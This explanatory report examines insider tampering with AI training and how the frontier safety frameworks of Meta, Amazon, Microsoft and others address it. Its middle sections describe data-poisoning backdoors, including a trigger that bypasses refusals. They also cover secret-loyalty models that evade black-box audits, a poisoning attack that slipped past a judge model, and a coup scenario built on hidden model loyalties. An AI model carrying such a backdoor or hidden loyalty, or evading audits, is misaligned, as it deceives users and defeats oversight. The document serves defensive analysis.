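# Insider tampering and training integrity in the frontier safety frameworks of Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and other developers

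## Two ways an insider can harm a model: copying it and changing it

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta a Frontier AI Framework, and xAI a Risk Management Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Sixteen companies committed to publishing one around the time of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

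In most of these frameworks, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as expert help with a biological weapon. It then tests its models for them and promises stronger protections once a model comes close. Some of these protections limit what users can get out of a deployed model, and others guard the model itself. METR groups the second kind under "Model Weight Security", which it defines as measures to prevent unauthorised actors from gaining access to the weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They determine what the model does, so anyone who has a copy of them has a copy of the model. METR found commitments to weight security in all of the twelve frameworks except Naver's.

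The definition fits a thief but not some employees. An engineer whose job is to train the model is an authorised actor, and if she wants to change how the model behaves, she has no reason to take the weights anywhere. A framework can therefore cover security at length without addressing the risk that she tampers with the model.

### How a developer makes a model

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, many of them from the public web. The largest collections contain trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate sample conversations written by staff, contractors or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that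 runs tests, or a second model that has learned what people prefer. The scores are called reward signals, and whoever decides what earns a reward has considerable influence over how the finished model behaves.

During training, the software saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and the developer eventually picks one to release. Once released, the model receives a system prompt before the user's first message. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

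At every one of these stages somebody has permission to make changes, because making changes is what the work consists of.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Information security distinguishes confidentiality, which means that secret information stays secret, from integrity, which means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies both terms to AI. A developer loses confidentiality when someone copies its weights, training data or algorithms, and loses integrity when someone tampers with the weights, the data, or the systems that train and serve the model. Banerjee and Aarne judge that confidentiality has received growing attention, notably from the RAND Corporation, whose security levels for model weights many frameworks cite, but that nobody has yet produced an equivalent for integrity.

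Training integrity is the assurance that only approved data, code, reward signals and settings went into a model, and that nobody altered it afterwards without approval. Tampering is a change made without proper authority. Permission to open a dataset does not by itself give permission to make a particular change to it, so an engineer with legitimate access can still tamper with the data.

Both ideas have precedents in older thinking about insiders, meaning employees, contractors and executives with legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, which covers harm that insiders do through authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition lists espionage and unauthorised disclosure, as well as the loss or degradation of an organisation's resources. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*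 (2026) lists three separate harms from insiders at AI companies: misusing a model, exfiltrating it and maliciously modifying it.

There are reported cases of both kinds of harm, though little about them is documented. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, describes the US charges against a Google employee accused of stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. It also cites a Chinese news report, relayed by Reuters, that an intern had sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code. Little about the intern's case is public, but if the account is right, a very junior person did this.

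Controls on copying a model do not catch harmful changes to it. Encryption protects stored weights from someone who steals a disk or breaks into a storage system. However, the training job has to decrypt the weights to update them, and an authorised person's change reaches the model through that job. Limits on outgoing traffic make copying slow and conspicuous because the weights of a large model make a very big file, but a harmful edit travels into the system and can be tiny. Restricted read access reduces the number of people who can open the weights, but someone who prepares training data may never need to open them.

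Strong logins, a smaller circle of trusted staff and defences against foreign hackers all hinder tampering as well as theft. But they do not cover an insider using access that she is supposed to have.

### Where a change can enter

An insider could alter a model's behaviour at six points, and each calls for a somewhat different control.

| Point of change | What an insider could alter | Kind of control |
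|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents, sample conversations, or the filters that screen them | A second approver for edits, records of origin, scans for suspicious material |
| Training code | The programs and settings that turn data into weights | Review by several people, a complete history of changes |
| Graders | What earns the model a reward | Review as for code, spot checks of scores against human judgement |
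| Checkpoints | The saved file, exchanged for another | Signed fingerprints, compared at each hand-over and in service |
| Late fine-tuning | A short extra round of training near or after release | A log of every run, fresh tests after each one |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Version history, a second approver, an alert on any change |

Much of the right-hand column is change control, in which one person proposes a change, another approves it, a log records it, and staff can reverse it. The strictest form is the two-person rule, under which nobody can complete a sensitive action alone.

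Checkpoints are the easiest point to defend. A developer can compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes, and regularly check that the model in service still matches it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this to guard against an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it in. They also want several people to authorise any release, with independent confirmation that the released model is the approved one. They worry less about crude damage to the weights, because random changes make the model visibly worse at its training task and the drop shows up in the logged checkpoints.

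The method does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no stable fingerprint to compare against. A developer could in principle record the data batch, the random seeds and the weights before and after each step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect the storage demands to be prohibitive at present. They suggest research on training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. A more basic limit is that a fingerprint taken at the end of training shows only that the weights have not changed since, so a model trained on bad data would still have a valid fingerprint.

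The system prompt, by contrast, is short, readable and quick to change. In 2025, someone made unauthorised changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. Banerjee and Aarne mention the system prompt only in a footnote, noting that a swapped prompt could also contain the phrase that sets off a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

### How much data does it take?

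Researchers long assumed that data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, required an attacker to control a fixed percentage of the data. If an attacker needed 0.1%, for example, growing datasets would gradually make the attack impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption at a larger scale than any earlier study.

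They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), on about twenty tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each made up of a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Three random seeds per configuration made 72 models in total. They then tested whether the trigger made each finished model produce gibberish, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They treated a rise of 50 in perplexity as a noticeable breakdown.

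The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack worked on the largest models even though they had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The second half of the paper is more relevant to insider tampering. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

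The paper acknowledges that these behaviours are simple, and its results don't show whether a more complicated disposition would need more data. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive a realistic round of post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with a frontier model. The result does undercut the assumption that a large dataset will make a small amount of bad data harmless, but it does not show how much bad data it would take to make a model loyal to somebody.

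### An engineer who edits the data

Suppose an engineer who is allowed to edit the post-training data adds a batch of conversations in which the assistant favours one politician in certain situations, and changes nothing else. The next training run uses this data. The resulting model is helpful, passes its capability tests and goes into service, and no weights leave the company.

When an insider who is allowed to edit training data tampers with it, controls against theft don't detect the change because nothing was stolen. She passes the permission check, and the access log shows an edit by someone whose job is editing. That record will matter to investigators later if she can't alter it. The fingerprint of the finished weights matches because the company computed it after the tampering. The remaining controls that could catch the change are a second person's review of the new data, a scan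 of the dataset, and tests of the finished model.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something close to this case. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. They trained the models to encourage users who showed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, and to behave normally otherwise. The training data included near misses, such as the same situation with a different politician, in which the model refused. In new conversations, models of all three sizes encouraged such users about 70% of the time, and did so for the wrong politician at most 1% of the time.

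They then audited the models through conversation alone, using five techniques with thirty attempts each. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, when they knew it might have a secret loyalty, or even when they knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. When they knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one of the three models, and several techniques still found nothing. In further runs, where poisoned examples made up between 3% and 12.5% of the data, the success rate with the same knowledge never exceeded 3.3%.

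Inspecting the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how worrying each was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned; at 3.125%, one of three was. They argue that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. That seems right if somebody follows up every flag, but the counts are very small, and they measure how many flags were correct rather than how many of the poisoned conversations were flagged. A random 100 conversations at 12.5% should include about 12 poisoned ones, so more than half of those probably did not get the top rating.

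The engineer might also be harder to catch than the experiment suggests. The experiment's poisoned conversations encouraged political violence and sabotage, which a monitor would probably flag, while praise for a politician looks much more like ordinary text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model acting as judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also suspect that post-training data, which is mostly private, gets less scrutiny than web text because companies expect attackers to come from outside.

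However, the narrow loyalty needed the whole training file, while a plain trigger-and-response backdoor in the same set-up took hold completely after fewer than 900 examples. Even the runs with diluted data exposed the model to poisoned examples about 48,000 times. A second person could notice an edit of that size if the rules require one to look, but an approver who reads only the title of the change would add very little.

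Of the available controls, an independent review of data changes and a scan of the dataset therefore offer the best chance of detecting the engineer's tampering before release. Talking to the finished model is unlikely to reveal it. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that examine a model's internals, but they cite earlier work in which simple probes of those internals detected some backdoors.

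### Secret loyalties and the people at the top

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve a particular person or group. The best-known argument for taking secret loyalties seriously is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. The report is about very small groups seizing control of a state. It assumes that AI systems have advanced well beyond those of 2025, outperform human experts, and do much of the work of governments and armies.

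The argument is roughly that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI systems replace them, a leader needs only the systems. Systems openly loyal to one person would attract scrutiny, so someone planning to seize power has reason to hide that loyalty. On this argument, the chief executive of an AI company is best placed to hide it, especially once AI systems carry out the company's research and no human colleagues are left to notice. The chief executive could have one generation of models build a hidden loyalty into the next, and so on, until some of the models controlled weapons.

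Davidson and colleagues concede that in April 2025, models that deceived their users were crude and easy to expose, and that inserting a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. They distinguish such a loyalty from a backdoor with a few fixed triggers because a loyal model would pursue its master's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for. They also accept that detection may keep pace, since auditors can test a model on as many inputs as they like, study its internals and search its training data. But they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or less access than they need.

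*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a later position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open models and that these evade black-box audits. Lamerton and Roger's models are narrow examples. But they built them openly, on their own copy of a public model, and had no colleagues to deceive. On this evidence, the concession about prominent systems still holds. How long it does depends largely on how many people keep reading the data and code.

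Researchers disagree about who the most likely culprit is. Davidson and colleagues name company leaders. Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are most likely to attack a model's integrity and rate insiders as moderately likely, though they note that a state may recruit an insider. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review. They add that junior researchers work directly on the data and weights and attract less attention.

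*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that different teams control different stages of development, so that no single team could carry a loyalty through every stage. It also recommends that several people review all the code, and that auditors, ideally from outside, see the training data, the code and its history as well as the model. Copies of the fingerprint should be kept in several safe places, and all these measures should bind senior executives. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* likewise asks developers to treat the integrity of the training pipeline as a security problem and to apply access rules to executives.

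Davidson and colleagues expect these measures to slow work down and possibly to create legal exposure, since a court can demand logs. Splitting up knowledge, according to Banerjee and Aarne, leaves the full picture with a handful of people. Two reviewers can also conspire. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader may abolish the rules, but they think that rules already in force, and government oversight from outside, are harder to remove than rules not yet in effect.

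### Five questions to put to a framework

Whether a framework covers the engineer, and the executive above her, comes down to five questions about its text.

1. Does the text name insiders? A general reference to "threat actors" is weaker than a mention of employees, contractors or executives, because it allows a company to plan only for outsiders.
2. Does it name modification as well as theft? Words such as "tampering", "sabotage", "poisoning" or "integrity" count if the text attaches them to the model or its training. A promise to prevent "unauthorised access" leaves the matter open.
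3. Does it protect anything besides weights? The engineer never touched the weights. Data, training code, graders and system prompts all shape behaviour.
4. Does it control changes by authorised staff? Restricted access alone does not do this. A second approver, a log that the person making the change cannot edit, or a separation of duties between teams would.
5. Does it provide a check on the finished model or on senior decision-makers? For the model this means a comparison with the approved version or a search for hidden behaviour, which differs from the usual tests for dangerous abilities. For executives it means that somebody can refuse them, or at least that somebody independent finds out.

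The answers describe only what a company has said in public, and the company may have controls that the text doesn't mention. It can have good reason not to publish them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers give most of their evidence on insider defences to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. But a company can say that it requires two people to approve a change to training data without revealing who they are or how the system enforces the rule.

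## 2023 to 2024: early commitments concentrate on stolen weights

AI companies promised to guard against insiders before any of them had published a framework. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) notes that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models.

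The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments by AI companies. In the third, the companies agreed to spend money on defences against hackers and insiders for model weights that are proprietary and "unreleased". To keep unreleased weights secret, they would treat them as core intellectual property and give access only to people whose jobs required it. They would also run a programme to detect insider threats, comparable to the protection for their most valuable trade secrets, and handle the weights in an environment secure enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

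These measures are all meant to stop copies of the weights from leaking. A trade secret loses its value when a competitor learns it, so a company protecting one has little reason to check whether an employee has secretly altered it. The introduction to the White House commitments gives companies a wider duty of "safeguarding their models against cyber and insider threats", and those threats could include sabotage. But the commitments themselves never mention tampering with a model or its training data. They require provenance only for AI-generated audio and visual content, and the testing they require covers weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias, but not behaviour that an insider might have planted.

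The word "unreleased" also fits theft better than tampering. Nobody can steal weights that a company has already published, so the protection can reasonably end on release. But if someone has altered the model, everyone who downloads the published weights gets the altered version, and the company cannot recall it. This risk matters most for developers such as Meta that have published the weights of major models.

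### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all seven companies from the White House announcement among the signatories. The other nine were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

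Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published their first frameworks that month because of that deadline.

The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also specifies what a framework had to contain. A company had to assess the risks of its models throughout their life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for these commitments and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking that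 they are met.

The commitments mention security in two places. In the opening paragraphs, the companies affirm a list of current best practices, one of which repeats the White House clause on insiders and unreleased weights. The paragraph on risk mitigations, which shapes what goes into a framework, gives "modifying system behaviours" and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as examples. The first example is the only mention of modification in the commitments, and it refers to changes that the company makes on purpose, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. No clause mentions modifying a model without permission.

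The paragraph on mitigations also omits insiders, so a company could satisfy it with a section on weight security that never mentions its own staff.

The companies agreed to assess risks during training, considering a model's capabilities, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their safeguards limit "foreseeable use and misuse". This duty could cover tampering on a generous reading, but an engineer who changes what earns a reward is helping to make the model, so she is not misusing it in the usual sense. Signatories were free to include such tampering in their assessments, but no provision specifically addressed it.

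### RAND's five security levels

Neither set of commitments defines adequate security. RAND tried to fill that gap with *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which describes what it would take to protect a frontier model's weights from attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. RAND observed that companies' early safety policies tied security to how dangerous a model was but lacked concrete security plans, and it offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

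RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts according to their methods chapter, or 31 according to their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, they compiled 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker against an ordinary technology company. RAND generally placed the defence against a method in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, then adjusted the results through further rounds of consultation. The levels therefore rest on structured expert opinion rather than on trials of the defences.

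The 38 methods fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
- AI-specific attacks, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- eavesdropping and other indirect access to data or networks
- physical break-ins
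- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, coercing or planting people

RAND left out the poisoning of training data because it is less likely to form part of a theft.

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. The right-hand column of this table lists measures relevant to insiders or unauthorised changes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Relevant measures added |
|---|---|---|
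| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access for relevant staff only, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider threat programme, two approvals for sensitive code, software checks against a trusted copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A delay for review of changes to code that handles the weights, stricter vetting |
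| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works with the protected system alone |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that promises only SL2 has therefore promised no specific defence against its own staff. RAND also warns that the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

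### What RAND recommends against insiders

The interviewed experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. According to RAND, recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume because a foreign agency can hide its identity and fit its story to the employee's convictions. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for instance, might agree to a scheme that appears to slow it down. The same approach could persuade an employee to alter a dataset.

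At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, rescreening every six months for those with sensitive access, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that led to an employee's conviction for taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND also recommends giving outside testers employee credentials so they can simulate an insider.

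RAND also recommends limiting what authorised people can do. Under its SL3 benchmark, at most 20 people can copy the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a key executive. Up to 50 people can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 can run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

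The 38 methods also include access that executives knowingly grant to an outsider, often in secret. At SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors and telling employees how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access if a senior official is involved. This would let employees bypass a compromised executive, though the reports RAND has in mind still concern someone gaining access to the weights.

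### Protection against changes

RAND limits its analysis to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and lists integrity among the important matters it leaves aside. Several of its measures would still hinder tampering. The two-approver rule at SL3 covers updates to sensitive code, and RAND insists that no feature or alternative route should let anyone bypass it. At SL4, changes to the code through which people access the weights must wait, for example 24 hours, so that several people can see them and object.

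Another measure is the "gold image", a protected, read-only copy of all software relevant to weight security. Staff frequently compare the software in use with this copy, and a mismatch may reveal a break-in or a mistake. RAND says companies could extend the method to the integrity of the whole system, which it calls "a separate security goal".

How much tampering these measures would catch depends on what counts as sensitive. RAND's definition includes code that can access the weights and code or settings that affect security. Training code has to access the weights, so a company could reasonably include it, but training data and graders don't obviously qualify. RAND discusses a private prefix placed before the user's message, essentially a system prompt, but as a defence against hostile users. It advises changing the prefix occasionally but does not separately ask for a second person to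 approve the new wording.

The engineer who slips biased conversations into the post-training data could therefore work at a company that meets SL3 in full. Her edit changes no security software or code, so the gold image still matches and the two-approver rule may never apply. The insider programme might deter her, especially since RAND suggests warning staff that the company will prosecute tampering with sensitive files, but the company can only prosecute tampering that someone notices.

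The difference between reading and changing weights is clearest in RAND's proposals for safer research access. One proposal gives trusted researchers a function that runs inputs through the model and returns the results of its final layer, and another that accepts the correction signals used in training. Together these functions support fine-tuning without letting anyone read the weights. Another proposal uses a server that accepts code and data freely but releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. Both designs make theft much harder but still let an authorised person train the model on any data she supplies.

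Even the specialised hardware that RAND envisages for SL5 would allow fine-tuning, with restrictions to stop anyone extracting the weights. SL5's supervision rule would require a second person to be present, but that person might see nothing odd about a routine training job if the bad data was already in the file.

Protection against theft can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) fail its SL3 conditions because they give full access to the weights. Researchers could still use them on an isolated network, but at higher cost and on a smaller scale.

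### Why theft came first

Developers had good reasons to begin with weights. Weights are the product of the money, data and research that went into a model, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, to use the model, needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which he might infer from the weights.

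A thief also escapes the developer's other safeguards. A company can monitor requests to its own service, block dangerous ones and suspend accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's computers, or get the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A company that discovers a tampered model, by contrast, can withdraw it and return to an earlier checkpoint if it still has a clean one.

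Theft is also easier to specify than tampering. It has occurred once a usable copy leaves the company's control, and security staff can set limits in bytes. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might be allowed one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than eighty years to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND tells companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size, but removing a tenth would still take about eight years. No comparable allowance exists for harmful edits, because a reviewer has to judge the content and purpose of a change as well as its size.

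Another reason RAND gives for leaving training data aside is that much of it comes from public sources or commercial suppliers and is less under the developer's exclusive control. This is a fair argument against trying to keep the data secret, but it does not show that the data is safe to train on, and it applies poorly to private post-training data.

Putting theft first is therefore sound, but it does not justify leaving tampering out of a framework. An altered model does its harm inside the company's own products, where the company supplies the computing power and the audience, and users trust the model because it carries the company's name. Filters that look for dangerous requests may miss the harm, since the user may have asked an innocent question. Withdrawing the model helps only after someone has discovered the change, and by then the model may have answered millions of people or helped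 write the code for its successor.

Theft and tampering also call for protection at different times. METR found that the early frameworks tied weight security to dangerous capabilities. This makes sense for theft, because a stolen model is less dangerous if it cannot help anyone build a weapon. But a model far below such a capability threshold can still be tampered with so that it favours a politician or gives slanted advice, and the damage depends more on how many people rely on it than on whether it has dangerous capabilities.

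## February 2025: the first frameworks of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft followed the Seoul pattern in their first frameworks but wrote different amounts about security. Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published on 3 February, covers security in three cells of a table. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers it in about a page. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has a short passage on it in the main text and a three-page appendix on how the company protects its systems in general.

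The five questions get these answers:

| Question | Meta | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are insiders named? | No | Yes, with vetting, monitoring and insider threat teams | Yes, for high-risk models |
| Is modification named? | No | In part: removing or bypassing guardrails | No |
| Is anything protected besides weights? | Only "access" to the model in general | Guardrails, code, checkpoints, "model systems or data" | Unspecified "key assets" |
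| Are changes by authorised staff controlled? | No | Yes for code, unstated for training data and rewards | No |
| Is there a check on the finished model or on executives? | Neither | Capability results also go to the security chief and lawyers | Internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting |

Amazon does best on the first four questions, partly because it published the most detail. It is harder to tell whether its controls would stop the engineer who edits the post-training data.

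### When the stronger protection begins

Meta's thresholds cover catastrophes from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons. For each kind, Meta wrote threat scenarios in which somebody uses a model to cause the catastrophe. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills learns to carry out complex chemical and biological work. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned deployment, in which case Meta stops developing it. A model that gives significant help without enabling a whole scenario is high risk, and Meta will not release it externally. Every other model is moderate risk, and Meta may release it.

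Meta's security measures follow the same three levels. At the critical level, Meta limits access to a small number of experts and adds protections against hacking and exfiltration. At the high level, it limits access to a core research team and adds the same protections. At the moderate level, Meta says only that security will depend on the release strategy.

A model that covertly favours a politician doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so Meta would rate it as moderate. Meta could then deploy it in Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp without any of the security measures that the framework specifies. The word "uniquely" in Meta's thresholds may exempt more models from those measures. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argues in its critique *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* that the word is unclear and narrows the thresholds. Because Meta ties its access limits to the thresholds, narrower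 thresholds also mean that it restricts access to fewer models.

Microsoft uses four risk levels, from low to critical, for three abilities: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. It screens its most advanced models for early signs of these abilities during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. Any model that qualifies for this screening receives "robust baseline security protection", but Microsoft doesn't explain what that includes. The measures it does describe begin at the high level, and a political slant is no particular reason for a model to be rated high.

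The Security Measures in Amazon's framework also depend on a threshold. Amazon tests whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations, or automate AI research. But it describes the controls in the framework's appendix as an existing baseline for all employees and services, so the engineer would face them regardless of what her model could do.

Tightening security late is a bigger problem with tampering than with theft. Suppose a company waits until a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. A thief who struck a month earlier has an older and probably weaker checkpoint. But a change that an insider made a month earlier may still be in the model, because training continued from the altered weights, and the new security measures would then protect the altered version. Further training on clean data might weaken the change, as it weakened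 the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but a company can't count on that.

The companies also differ on whether mitigations can lower the level of security a model requires. Microsoft sets security by the model's score before mitigations. This makes sense, because anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the mitigations. Meta takes mitigations into account when it decides whether a model is critical, and it tries to bring high-risk models down to moderate. Those models then fall under the moderate row of the table, where the framework guarantees no particular security. The lower rating is valid only while the mitigations stay in place, and Meta describes no protection against an employee who removes them.

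### The threats that each company names

The only threats in Meta's security text are "hacking" and "exfiltration". A hacker who breaks in could alter a model as well as copy it, so defences against hacking also protect training from outsiders, although Meta doesn't give that as their purpose. Exfiltration covers copying by anyone, including staff. Neither term covers an employee who logs in as usual and changes something she is allowed to change. The access limits would reduce the number of such employees, but an engineer who prepares post-training data would probably be on a core research team and so would still have access.

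Meta promises to protect critical models only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The technology news site 9to5Mac read this as an admission that containment may not be possible. Meta is candid about feasibility, since RAND thought SL5 was still out of reach and one of Meta's own scenarios involves a model that breaks into a fully patched corporate network with no human help. The commercial condition is harder to defend because it lets Meta weigh the cost of a protection against its business interests, even for models it considers too dangerous to develop further.

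The qualifier doesn't appear at the high level, so on a literal reading Meta makes a firmer promise for its less dangerous models. Perhaps Meta expects stronger attackers to target a critical model, or the drafting is loose. The difference doesn't affect the engineer's case, because the engineer neither hacks nor exfiltrates.

Meta's method of choosing risks also steers it away from tampering. In all of Meta's scenarios, somebody uses a finished model to do harm, and the Center for AI Policy objects that the framework deals only with misuse. But the framework's stated scope also includes catastrophes that result directly from a model's development, which Meta defines as training, fine-tuning and evaluation. Sabotage during fine-tuning could fall within that scope.

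A model with a secret loyalty would still have to meet Meta's four criteria. There must be a plausible route to the outcome that Meta can simulate, the outcome must be catastrophic, existing tools must be unable to produce it, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The model might meet the first three if AI systems become as powerful as Davidson and colleagues assume. Whether it meets the fourth could depend on how Meta releases it, since Meta can withdraw a model from its own products but can't recall one that other people have downloaded.

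Unlike Meta, Microsoft explicitly mentions insiders, promising that high-risk models will have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This is close to RAND's description of SL3. Microsoft lists RAND's report among several outside standards whose practices it applies "as relevant and appropriate", which lets Microsoft choose which practices to apply.

Microsoft's example measures mostly concern access and copying. For its most capable models, it limits access to the weights to core research, safety and security teams, maintains the access lists, encrypts the weights, and uses several layers of security in case one fails. The engineer may well belong to one of the permitted teams, and encryption doesn't hinder her.

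Microsoft also promises security red teaming, in which testers simulate attackers "seeking to steal the model weights". This can show Microsoft where its defences against copying fail, but not whether anyone would notice an altered dataset. For a simple test of that, Microsoft could give a tester an engineer's login, as RAND recommends for simulating insiders, and have her add a harmless, marked batch of conversations to a training set, then see whether anyone asks about the batch before the training run begins.

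Microsoft admits that security practice for critical models needs further work. It expects to use "tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. "Tamper-resistant" here describes the engineer's computer, not the model. Such a computer would make it harder for an outsider to take over an engineer's session and alter a training run, and fuller logs would help investigators reconstruct what the engineer herself had done. Both benefits are incidental, and the bandwidth limit would not stop an engineer from altering the run herself.

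Amazon's security provisions cover one form of tampering as well as theft. Amazon says its Security Measures should prevent "unauthorized access to model weights or guardrails", because a malicious actor could otherwise remove or bypass the guardrails. Disabling a guardrail changes how the deployed system behaves, even if nothing is stolen. Meta's and Microsoft's security sections do not mention this form of tampering.

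How much the clause covers depends on what counts as a guardrail. Amazon uses the word most directly for filters that check users' requests and the model's answers while the model is running. But its Safety Measures also include alignment training, the post-training that teaches a model to behave as Amazon intends. On a broad reading, someone who spoils that training removes a guardrail too. Even then, the clause would not cover the engineer, because her access is authorised. Her model also still refuses to help with weapons, whereas Amazon is concerned that users could get at dangerous capabilities.

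### Amazon's existing controls, one by one

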